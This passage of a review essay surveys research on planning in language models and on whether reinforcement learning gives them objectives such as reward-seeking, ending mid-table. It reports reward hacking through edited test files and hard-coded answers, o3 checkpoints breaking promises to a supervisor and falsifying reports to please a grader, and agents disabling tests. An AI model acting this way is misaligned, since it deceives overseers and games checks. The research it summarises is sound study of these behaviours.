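Both conditions require an intervention, because a probe can predict future words that the model isn't planning. For example, the output of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many steps ahead. Dong and co-workers trained probes to predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. Hanna and Ameisen repeated this and got good predictions for some models. They then replaced all the activations at the end of one prompt with those from a prompt that led to a different animal. The model introduced that different animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases.

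In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters write long lists of random heights, and predicted later numbers from the models' earlier activations. The predictions quickly got worse for numbers further ahead, but improved as the list grew. The same doubt applies here, because the improvement might come from planning that strengthens over time, or the lists may just have settled into a pattern.

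Hanna and Ameisen used five Qwen3 models in their main experiment, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Alibaba trained them all on the same amount of text, so this is a cleaner test of size than most. The models completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected answer is "an accountant". Of the 458 descriptions, 353 required "a" and 105 required "an". A model that always chose "a" would be right 77 per cent of the time, so the researchers reported recall separately for each article, which is how often the model produced that article when it was required.

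All five models had high recall for "a". The two smallest never produced "an", the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models sometimes did, and only the 14-billion-parameter model had recall above 0.8 for "an". In that model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is" and activated other features that promote "an". So in this case the model represents the noun and derives the article from it, which the informal 2020 test on GPT-3 couldn't establish.

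Two interventions supported this account. When a model had answered correctly, the researchers set the features for the planned word to zero, and the probability of "an" fell. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", they multiplied those features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect when the right answer was "a", which suggests that the models produce "a" by default and use the planned word only to switch to "an".

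The features for "accountant" might have pushed the output towards "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To test this, the researchers changed these features while holding all the others fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of it must pass through intermediate features. A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, in which case choosing "an" would just be starting to write that word. This explanation is less plausible for their second task, which contained sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models always continued correctly with "is" when one animal was left. Smaller models often wrote things like "there are 1 dog", which means they had computed the number but hadn't used it to choose the verb.

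The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models seem to have an unreliable version of the same mechanism. Many features for the planned word were active when they correctly chose "an", and far fewer when they failed. The ability also varied between languages. In a small test on Chinese measure words, which must match the noun that follows, swapping the planned noun changed the measure word as expected in about 20 to 52 per cent of cases, generally more often in larger models. With the Spanish articles "el" and "la", the researchers found few planning features, and their interventions had little effect.

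These results support the view that larger models do more internal planning, but only one word ahead. They also suggest that compute alone isn't enough. Qwen3-1.7B took slightly more compute to train than GPT-3, yet its instruction-tuned version always chose "a". Instruction tuning wasn't necessary. The base models, which lack it, were slightly better than the tuned ones at choosing "an" from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, though only the tuned models became reliable at choosing "is".

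### Rhymes with little preparation

Hanna and Ameisen also gave the Qwen3 models 985 first lines of couplets to complete. The 14-billion-parameter model found an exact rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, but mostly without planning its line as Claude had. The larger models usually wrote much of the second line before the rhyme had any influence. Then features that signal the approaching end of a line made the network attend to the end of the first line and copy its rhyme sound.

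To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different one. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, which meets the condition for forward planning. Backward planning also requires the words leading up to the new rhyme to make it more likely. The researchers removed the last word from both the altered and the original lines, then had the model complete them while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the altered wording had done little to make that rhyme more likely.

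In a few couplets, however, the 14-billion-parameter model had features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night", before it wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen activated features like these while the models continued simple children's stories. In one story, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". Even with the largest model, only about a tenth of the outputs contained the chosen word, made sense up to that point and had wording that prepared for it.

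In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found more preparation in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "light", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sing", and added 1.5 times the difference while the model read a line that rhymes with "sing". One model had followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with the intervention it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

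The researchers tested for backward planning by deleting the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then having the model complete the rest. For example, "Bathed in a golden" leads naturally to "light" even without the rest of the couplet. All 23 models restored a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and they usually did about as well on lines written under the intervention. When the researchers applied the same method to questions, steering a model towards a different answer changed whether it wrote "a" or "an" before that answer. The effects were generally stronger in larger models and in those tuned to follow instructions.

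Both studies found that planning improves with size, but they differ on how much the models prepare for a rhyme. This may be partly because Maar and colleagues compared the models with chance, which can reveal a slight preference for the right words. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while they compared the two contexts, which could have hidden a small benefit. The preparation may also be confined to the last few words of a line. In Google's Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the effect to two attention heads, which affected the choice of words mainly near the end of the line. That fits Hanna and Ameisen's "in the night" example, but neither result shows a Qwen or Gemma model shaping a whole line around its ending.

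### Size and the line break

Several groups have looked in other models for the kind of plan that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude at the line break. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the line about the carrot to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features for a later word that, when suppressed, would remove that word from the text and change both the next word and the words in between. They found none. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write it, so Gemma, unlike Claude, appears to have improvised.

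Yet the same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. In one task it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which is position 1 in Python. After writing the name of the list, the model added a comma because it was going to specify that position. When the researchers suppressed features for the coming "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. On other tasks, and even on other tokens in the same program, the model improvised. The base version also planned, but less successfully, so instruction tuning seems to have refined an ability that text prediction had already produced.

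In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In the Gemma model, injecting a word at the line break made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 attempts, but didn't change the rhyme. For example, injecting "around" produced "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the original poem's rhyme. To avoid depending on the choice of features, Jacopin then replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that was identical except for the rhyme word just before the break. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

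Jacopin argues that this limits where Claude's behaviour occurs but doesn't refute it, since Claude is probably hundreds of times larger. He also found that the effect of such an injection depends heavily on which feature is used. In one small Qwen model, one feature for the target word raised the word's probability 3.5-fold, while another raised it 33,860-fold. A failed injection is therefore weak evidence against planning. His replacement of the whole line break is more convincing, though he could run it on only one model.

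If planning depended on model size, plans should start to appear at the line break somewhere above 2.6 billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for such plans in 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyme word from the activations at the line break, and compared these with probes at the first word of the new line. The line-break probes' advantage grew with model size in all three families, rising in Gemma-3 from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, only the largest models showed a clear advantage.

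They then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. For example, while a model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "fright", they replaced some of its activations with those from the same line ending in "fear", and checked whether the new line rhymed with "fear". The table gives results for some of the models, with activations replaced in every layer at either the last word of the first line or the line break.

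| Model | Parameters | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

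Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the effect there peaked at 0.63 in layer 33 (95 per cent interval 0.48 to 0.78). Patching the last word stopped working at around layer 30, when the information had already moved to the line break. Five attention heads moved nearly all of it. The study used only five pairs of prompts, and the effect varied a good deal between them, but the difference from the other models is far too large for that to explain.

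Size alone doesn't explain this ability. Within the Gemma-3 family, it seems to appear suddenly with size, absent at 12 billion parameters and strong at 27 billion. But patching the line break did almost nothing in Qwen3-32B, which is slightly larger than Gemma-3-27B, or in Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice its size. Maar and colleagues had found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B and also in Gemma2 9B, which is smaller than the Gemma-3 model that showed no effect. Steering worked in the base versions of both, so instruction tuning wasn't the cause. Something else in how Google built or trained these two models must matter, and nobody has yet identified it.

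But a model without a plan at the line break may still plan later, since it can attend back to the last word of the first line at any point in the new line and could use the rhyme to choose its words. Successfully patching that last word doesn't show that a model plans, either. Replacing the word's activations in every layer is much like giving the model a different word to read, and a model that looked for a rhyme only at the end of the new line would respond in the same way. So these experiments show where a model keeps the rhyme, but not whether it chooses the words in between to lead up to it. The tests of backward planning are better evidence of that, and they suggest a gradual improvement with size.

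Ma and Rui's probes also give some support to the sceptics of 2020, who expected lookahead to help mainly where later words are predictable. On ordinary text, probes trained to predict the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, even though the rhyme word in the couplets was about as far away.

All the open models in these studies have fewer parameters than GPT-3, though several were trained with more compute. It is therefore uncertain whether the trend continues beyond GPT-3's size. Claude 3.5 Haiku may be larger, but Anthropic hasn't published its size.

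### Recalling a word or comparing candidates

A model can plan a word ahead without searching, which would mean comparing possibilities against an objective. In the accountant example there are almost no possibilities to compare, because the description fits one profession. The network activates features for that profession, and these features promote "an". This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, but it amounts to recalling an answer and choosing a word that fits it.

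Claude's couplet is better evidence of search. The rhyme sound activated two candidates, and the mention of a carrot presumably favoured "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model used "habit" instead. One could say that the model generated candidates, scored them by how active they were, and kept the highest-scoring one. That would resemble the competition between directions in the Sokoban agent.

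But that description fits nearly everything a language model does, because its last layer always ranks its whole vocabulary. A model asked to name the capital of Australia will give some probability to Sydney and more to Canberra, and if someone suppressed "Canberra" it might well answer "Sydney". If ranking were enough to make a system an optimiser, an ordinary image classifier would be one too, and Hubinger and colleagues meant their definition to exclude systems like that.

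The Sokoban agent does more than rank routes, because it strengthens or weakens them according to where they lead. The equivalent in Claude would be a rhyme word that became active at the line break and then faded because no sensible line could end with it. Lindsey and colleagues traced the influence in the other direction, from the planned word to the line. Their results could fit a model that compares whole lines, but a simpler explanation is that "rabbit" was chosen for its associations with the carrot and the rhyme, and Claude then wrote a line to fit.

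One way to tell these apart would be to ask for a second line of only three words in a poem whose most obvious rhyme needs a long build-up. If the model compares candidate rhymes by the lines that could lead to them, the obvious rhyme should weaken from layer to layer at the line break as an easier one replaces it. If the model only recalls a word, the obvious rhyme should stay strong and the line should be poor.

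*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing that a language model keeps several complete plans available. The researchers trained transformers with the architecture of the smallest GPT-3 model to find paths through networks of numbered points. Each puzzle had two correct paths and one decoy, which shared no intermediate points. When a model had given one correct path, the researchers measured how much its activations before the answer revealed about the other correct path and the decoy. They used mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

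For paths of four points, the activations carried 7.6 times as much information about the correct path the model didn't write down as about the decoy. For paths of six points, which the model solved only 60 per cent of the time, the ratio was 1.45. So the model had distinguished an unused path that would have worked from one that wouldn't. However, the researchers didn't intervene on the activations, so they couldn't tell whether the model had chosen between the two correct paths. A network that traced links back from the goal would pick up both without comparing them.

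The same study found that how far ahead a model plans depends on what it has to write. In models trained on an artificial grammar, the activations before the first word carried much less information about later words, and the measure fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth word after the first. On the short paths, the activations carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal.

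Nobody has found a general planning routine that serves all these tasks. Maar and colleagues report that the attention heads that carry a rhyme forward in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen expect models to learn planning piecemeal, starting with common tasks where it reduces the loss most, as the sceptics would predict. This also makes it less likely that planning for a rhyme is an early form of planning that could serve a persistent objective.

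### How many steps fit in one pass

Rhymes and articles need very little planning, so a frontier model might handle them easily and still be unable to plan further ahead. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many steps a model can plan in a single forward pass. In its puzzle, several branches of equal length lead away from a starting point. The model gets a jumbled list of the links and a target at the end of one branch, and has to name the first point on the way there. Nothing near the start shows which branch is correct, so the model has to follow the links through the whole branch.

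A transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, could plan along branches three steps long. After fine-tuning on the puzzle, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached only five steps, though Qwen3-32B has 20,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, reached seven when given examples in its prompt, with its written reasoning switched off. These figures are generous, because Xu and colleagues counted a depth as reached if the model did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches. Newer models may do better, especially GPT-6 Astra with its looped layers.

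The models struggled mainly to find the method, and less to carry it out. Models trained directly on six-step puzzles never got beyond guessing, but some trained on five-step puzzles could then solve puzzles of up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues gave each model puzzles of only one length and rewarded only the final answer, so a model that could follow most of a branch scored no better than one that guessed. The number of layers doesn't explain the limit, since Qwen3-32B has 64, and Saparov and co-workers had earlier trained small transformers to plan at least 15 steps by mixing easy puzzles with hard ones.

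Hubinger and colleagues anticipated this obstacle in 2019, when they warned that gradient descent may never assemble a search whose parts are useless on their own. But the obstacle is unusually severe in the puzzle. Ordinary text contains easy problems as well as hard ones, so a model could learn to plan one step ahead from the easy ones before it had to plan several.

A model can solve even seven steps of this puzzle without search, because only one link leads back from each point and it can simply follow the branch from the target to the start. The small transformer's attention patterns suggest that it did this. When the fine-tuned models failed on longer branches, they usually named a point on the correct branch that was too far along, as if they had started tracing it back and run out of steps. By contrast, when Xu and colleagues trained models to write the steps out, the models solved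 twenty-step puzzles after only 20 weight updates.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining puts little pressure on models to plan further. If a model predicts "a" where the text has "an", it incurs a small loss on that token, then continues from the correct article in the text. In reinforcement learning, it would have to continue from its own "a". They expect this to put more pressure on models to plan, but they didn't test it.

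## Whether reinforcement learning gives models an objective of their own

Claim (c) requires an objective that guides a model's choices across many tasks. Reward is the obvious candidate, because reinforcement learning scores nearly everything a model attempts, and a model that pursued a high score would do well at all of it. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training doesn't usually produce models that pursue reward.

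### What reward does to a model

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning that Turner considered, a method called REINFORCE, the training program updates the weights after each attempt y at a task x:

θ ← θ + η R ∇ log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability the model gave to that attempt and R is the reward. R only sets the size of the update. The model doesn't receive it as an input and need not represent it at all. The update strengthens whatever computation led to the attempt.

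On Turner's account, reward reinforces thoughts about reward only if those thoughts helped to produce the rewarded behaviour. For example, a model fixing a bug might make its code handle empty lists on one attempt because the user will need that, and on another because it expects a hidden test. If both attempts pass, training strengthens both ways of thinking. A robot that has earned its rewards by picking up rubbish has mostly had thoughts about rubbish reinforced. If it later discovers a button that delivers reward directly, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would train it to care about the button and leave the rubbish lying around.

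Turner disputed the argument that because training selects for high reward, it must produce models that want reward. Turner argued that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that want genetic fitness. In a maze where every door is red, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching doors and for reaching red things.

Turner later limited the argument to policy-gradient methods, the family that includes REINFORCE. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Another critic called policy-gradient methods largely obsolete and said that they don't cover language models. That seems wrong, since the usual methods for training reasoning models are policy-gradient methods.

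Turner's own later correction weakens the 2022 argument more. That argument assumed that an agent would acquire other goals before it learned what reward was. By 2025 Turner had recognised that a language model already knows about reward from pretraining, so thoughts about graders can occur, and gain strength, from the start of reinforcement learning. The original essay had also raised the possibility that, in a broad curriculum, thinking about reward could help with both mazes and sonnets, while a thought about rhyme helps only with sonnets. This possibility bears directly on claim (c) and resembles Hubinger and colleagues' argument that diversity favours general procedures. Turner answered that broad training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the various tasks.

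Evidence against Turner would be a model that optimises for reward, which the essay defines as reliably taking reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In 2025 Turner set a stricter standard for a prediction, under which a system with ordinary training must make this choice more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks and also try to influence the reward signal itself. Hard-coding the answers to unit tests wouldn't qualify, because the model has only found an unintended way to do what the tests check. The evidence favoured Turner by that standard. When Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards altering its own reward function, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

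But a model could care about its grader without tampering with anything, and Turner knew of no reliable test for whether one does. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it might be speaking loosely, imitating stories about AI, or seeking reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

A team from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, proposed such a test in July 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scoring program in an evaluation, or a monitor in deployment. A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers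 intend usually behave alike, because graders mostly reward the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers made the model believe that what the grader rewards conflicts with what the developers intend.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because capable models suspect a test. GPT-5.5 recognised one such conflict as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. Another model sided with users because it decided graders would reward that, which would make a reward-seeking model look as if it weren't seeking reward. The team instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers written as if some false claim were true. In one set, the false claim is that OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The documents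 describe only what each party prefers. They never show a model acting on those preferences, because the fine-tuned model might simply copy the behaviour.

The second party is essential. In early trials with only one, the team gave a model already trained to please OpenAI's leadership documents in which EU law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and it switched to comprehensions. In the same way, a model that only wanted to help users might infer that users like whatever the grader likes. So each copy learns about two parties with opposite preferences, and a second copy learns the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, defines the result for a feature f as

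grader gap = rate of f (grader prefers f, other party prefers its opposite) − rate of f (grader prefers the opposite, other party prefers f).

Suppose the first copy, which believes the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, uses comprehensions 80 per cent of the time. The second copy has the opposite beliefs and uses them 30 per cent of the time. The grader gap is 80 − 30 = 50 points. A model that followed users' preferences instead would produce a negative gap. If reading about comprehensions only made the model use them more, both rates would rise and the gap would stay near zero.

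When the team averages over several features, it uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a rate already near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move. In the example, 80 per cent becomes 1.39 and 30 per cent becomes −0.85, a gap of about 2.2.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps pointed to the intended party every time. On the three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, though less than the unmodified model did. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in a model than at establishing whom the model favours overall.

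### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run that improved the capabilities of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, none of which had received safety training. The team fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. They then ran the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

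The average gap in the grader's favour grew against all three other parties from the early to the late checkpoint. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't just become more willing to obey anyone with authority. The gap clearly grew on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises. Results were mixed on a set of programming exercises that the model worked through as an agent, perhaps because it recalled the documents less often there.

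The comparison between checkpoints is the strongest part of the study. If the memos about graders were more convincing than those about users, that would bias every checkpoint but wouldn't explain a rise. Later checkpoints might absorb documents better or reason for longer, but the team examined these explanations and found them inadequate. The checkpoints all come from one network, so the number of parameters can't have caused the change. This is some of the most direct evidence that training for outcomes matters separately from size, though it comes from a single run.

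The team then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. The model needed a file-editing tool to finish a programming task, but to get the necessary permissions it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
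|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before the fine-tuning, so nearly all the change came from the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty. That copy usually left the task unfinished, although it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. This comes close to Turner's criterion of preferring reward without completion. But reward may not explain the result, because there are other reasons to keep a promise and the documents may have made honesty more prominent in general. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke far fewer promises than before the fine-tuning. In a second test, where a model can avoid penalties by falsifying regulatory reports, the gap between the two copies was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

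Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, that is, to earn high scores by exploiting flaws in the grader. These models had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned to reward-hack less strongly. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so the training seems to have taught gpt-oss-120b something broader than how to edit them. A model could also reward-hack without representing a grader at all, for example by learning to mark difficult tests as "skip".

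### What the gap leaves open

The grader gap measures how far behaviour depends on beliefs, but it can't show that the model searches. A model that chooses single quotation marks because graders like them needs only to recall one fact and apply it. The team didn't look for any process that compares alternatives.

In one transcript, the late checkpoint does compare two options, which are to report honestly that it can't finish the task or to make the promise and break it. It predicts that after an honest report the unit tests would fail and the grader would mark it down, so it decides on the false promise. This is a very short written search that selects by expected grade. However, the researchers say they cherry-picked their transcripts, and written reasoning may not reflect what determined the choice.

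The results do show that something in the late checkpoint's weights uses beliefs about the grader. If training had instilled a fixed preference for loops or for broken promises, changing those beliefs would have made little difference. Demski counts an objective as explicit if the goal is stored separately from knowledge. In this limited sense, the late checkpoint passes his test more convincingly than the networks that fit lines to the data in their prompts.

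The gap also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that uses approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding changes to its weights. In an online discussion of o3's behaviour, one participant argued that blatant reward-seeking counts against the second possibility, because a model with long-term plans would be foolish to reveal its misalignment for one test. Another replied that the model might correctly expect no serious retraining over a toy example, and that OpenAI had in fact released o3. The reply seems right as long as the stakes are low, so open reward-seeking is weak evidence against deceptive alignment.

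If a model did search for whatever its grader would score highest, its mesa-objective would match the base objective. Turner noted that such a model would literally solve inner alignment. But it would still be misaligned with its developers, who wanted honest reports and working code and used the grader only to get them.

### Graders in activations and in writing

Other work has looked for signs that models think about graders without first altering the models' beliefs, including two findings by Anthropic that Højmark and colleagues summarise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that a monitor reading the model's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that linear probes could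 distinguish training environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones, and that the distinction grew over training. When Anthropic altered the activations to weaken the representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. The intervention is the most important result because it suggests that the model was using this information, though it doesn't establish what for.

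OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) studied written reasoning in the same o3 run. It defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. For example, a model filling in a survey might reason about whether a hidden evaluation will compare its answers. Metagaming rose during training in tests of both alignment and capabilities. In one environment it rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase.

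A model can think about its grader and then ignore it, so metagaming isn't the same as reward-seeking. Safety training reduced metagaming much less in one test than in another. Between the end of the capabilities run and the released o3, it fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent on an impossible coding task, but from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent in the test about falsifying reports. Misaligned actions in the reports test fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight in the reports test or had only stopped writing about it.

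### Graded work and ordinary use

A writer who regularly used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 raised the main objection to treating all this behaviour as a general drive. METR, which tests AI agents, had found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up, yet the writer had never seen Sol cheat in ordinary use. If Sol treated every request as a test, it would search for answer keys that don't exist, and nobody would pay for it. The writer suggested that models pursue reward mainly in contexts that look like graded episodes, with a well-defined task and some sign of a score.

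The writer had noticed something similar at home. When Claude models received a numerical score after each attempt, they exploited flaws in the scoring and neglected its purpose. When the writer replaced the score with the marking criteria, as a guide to the kind of result wanted, the models used sensible judgement again. This is an anecdote, but the comparison would be easy to repeat rigorously.

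The writer also distinguished flexibly pursuing reward from having habits that reward trained in. Fable, for example, has verbal mannerisms that probably pleased an automatic judge in training. A user can convince it that they are annoying, and it will explain why. It still keeps using them, whereas a model pursuing approval would adapt. On this view, many everyday complaints about models are about learned habits.

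A researcher on the reward-seeking study replied that evidence from several models contradicted the essay, and that people regularly saw models cheat in everyday coding. The researcher also doubted that Sol's skill at open-ended software design had simply generalised from tasks with checkable answers, as the essay's writer supposed, because developers probably have other models grade such work against written criteria. The writer called the study very interesting and was already convinced that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants, but disagreed about when they do so. The researcher considered this a far weaker claim than the essay had seemed to make.

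They also argued about metagaming. The writer objected that whether grading lies "outside the story" depends on the intentions of the prompt's author, who may or may not want the model to think about how it will be marked. The model can't see those intentions. The researcher conceded that the concept was loose and needed improving, but pointed out that the original post hadn't called metagaming harmful in itself.

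Another commenter thought supervision mattered more than grading. This person had left agents to work for hours until a few hundred tests passed, then found that the agents had disabled 15 tests as impossible and hard-coded answers to others. Long unsupervised runs also look like reinforcement learning episodes, so it is hard to tell from everyday experience whether supervision or grading matters more.

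The study and the objection are more compatible than they appear. Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, and nearly all their tests involved coding, where signs of grading are common. In OpenAI's samples of real use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of internal conversations with its coding agent and about 0.03 per cent of ChatGPT's replies. These low rates fit the writer's view, though they cover only what models write down. One could test this directly by giving the two copies with opposite beliefs the same task twice, once with a visible score and once during a friendly conversation. If the writer is right, the grader gap should be much smaller in the conversation.

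### Goals that come from the prompt

If models seek reward only in some contexts, their objective elsewhere presumably comes from the prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, first released in February 2026, Arghal, Chen and colleagues examined how one model represents such an objective. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, a text map of a walled grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

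When the model needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. When it strayed from the best route, 75 per cent of the wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, this habit from training competes with the goal in the prompt.

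To see what the model represented, the researchers trained small neural networks to reconstruct the grid from its activations. These probes identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly and placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, even on the largest grids. A linear probe did much worse, identifying 39 per cent of squares correctly on 11-by-11 grids, compared with 76 per cent for the small network. The prompt contains the whole map, so it isn't surprising that the activations carry some of it, and a probe with a thousand hidden units may compute part of the reconstruction itself.

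The reconstructed maps might explain the model's mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, as though the model were pursuing the goal with an imprecise idea of where things were. Over all moves, however, the real grid predicted the model's behaviour better than the reconstruction did. The reconstruction did better only when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, which also makes agreement more likely.

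Another decoder, used to read the model's next ten moves, got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned in writing and 66.5 per cent afterwards. It predicted the first five moves exactly in 7.3 per cent of cases before the reasoning and in fewer afterwards. Random guessing would succeed in 0.1 per cent of cases, but beating chance is a weak test because the best route through the grid often continues in a straight line. Reasoning seems to have made the next move easier to decode at the expense of later ones.

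The interventions didn't confirm these probe results. Replacing a single layer's activations at the positions where the probes had decoded the map didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, and then only at the map itself or just before the model gave its move. Arghal and colleagues leave the causal question open. This is weaker evidence of internal planning than the results from the Sokoban agent, whose plans researchers could redirect. It is no evidence for claim (c), because the model has the goal only while the prompt supplies it.

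### Habit, model of the grader or mesa-objective

Habit explains some of the behaviour that models learn through reinforcement learning. Fable's mannerisms persist after their original purpose has gone, as Turner's account of how reward works predicts. But habit doesn't explain the behaviour of the late o3 checkpoint, whose honesty depended on what it believed the grader would reward.

That checkpoint is best described as having learned a model of the grader, which guides its behaviour in some contexts. The same dependence on the grader's criteria appeared in choices about quotation marks, loops, promises and official reports, so this learned model is the strongest candidate so far for an objective that persists across prompts. Outcome training had strengthened it without any change in the network's size. But the checkpoint had no safety training, nearly all the tasks involved code, and evidence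 suggests that released models seldom write about graders in ordinary use.

Calling it a mesa-objective in the 2019 sense would require evidence that the model searches through alternatives and chooses between them by the grade it expects. Building on Anthropic's intervention on Fable, researchers could start by changing the grade the model expects for one possible action and checking whether its choice changes accordingly. They could then look for the same effect in conversation and in long projects. Nobody has yet reported such an experiment.

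## Whether larger models behave more as if they had one goal

A model with a persistent objective should pursue the same goal from one run to the next. If scaling produces such models, larger ones should fail in more consistent ways, and their preferences should contradict each other less. Researchers have tested both predictions, with apparently opposite results. Both tests examine behaviour, so at best they reveal what Hubinger and colleagues called the behavioural objective.

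### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. They gave a model the same task many times and split its average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. In the following examples, the right answer is 0.

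| Answers over many runs | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
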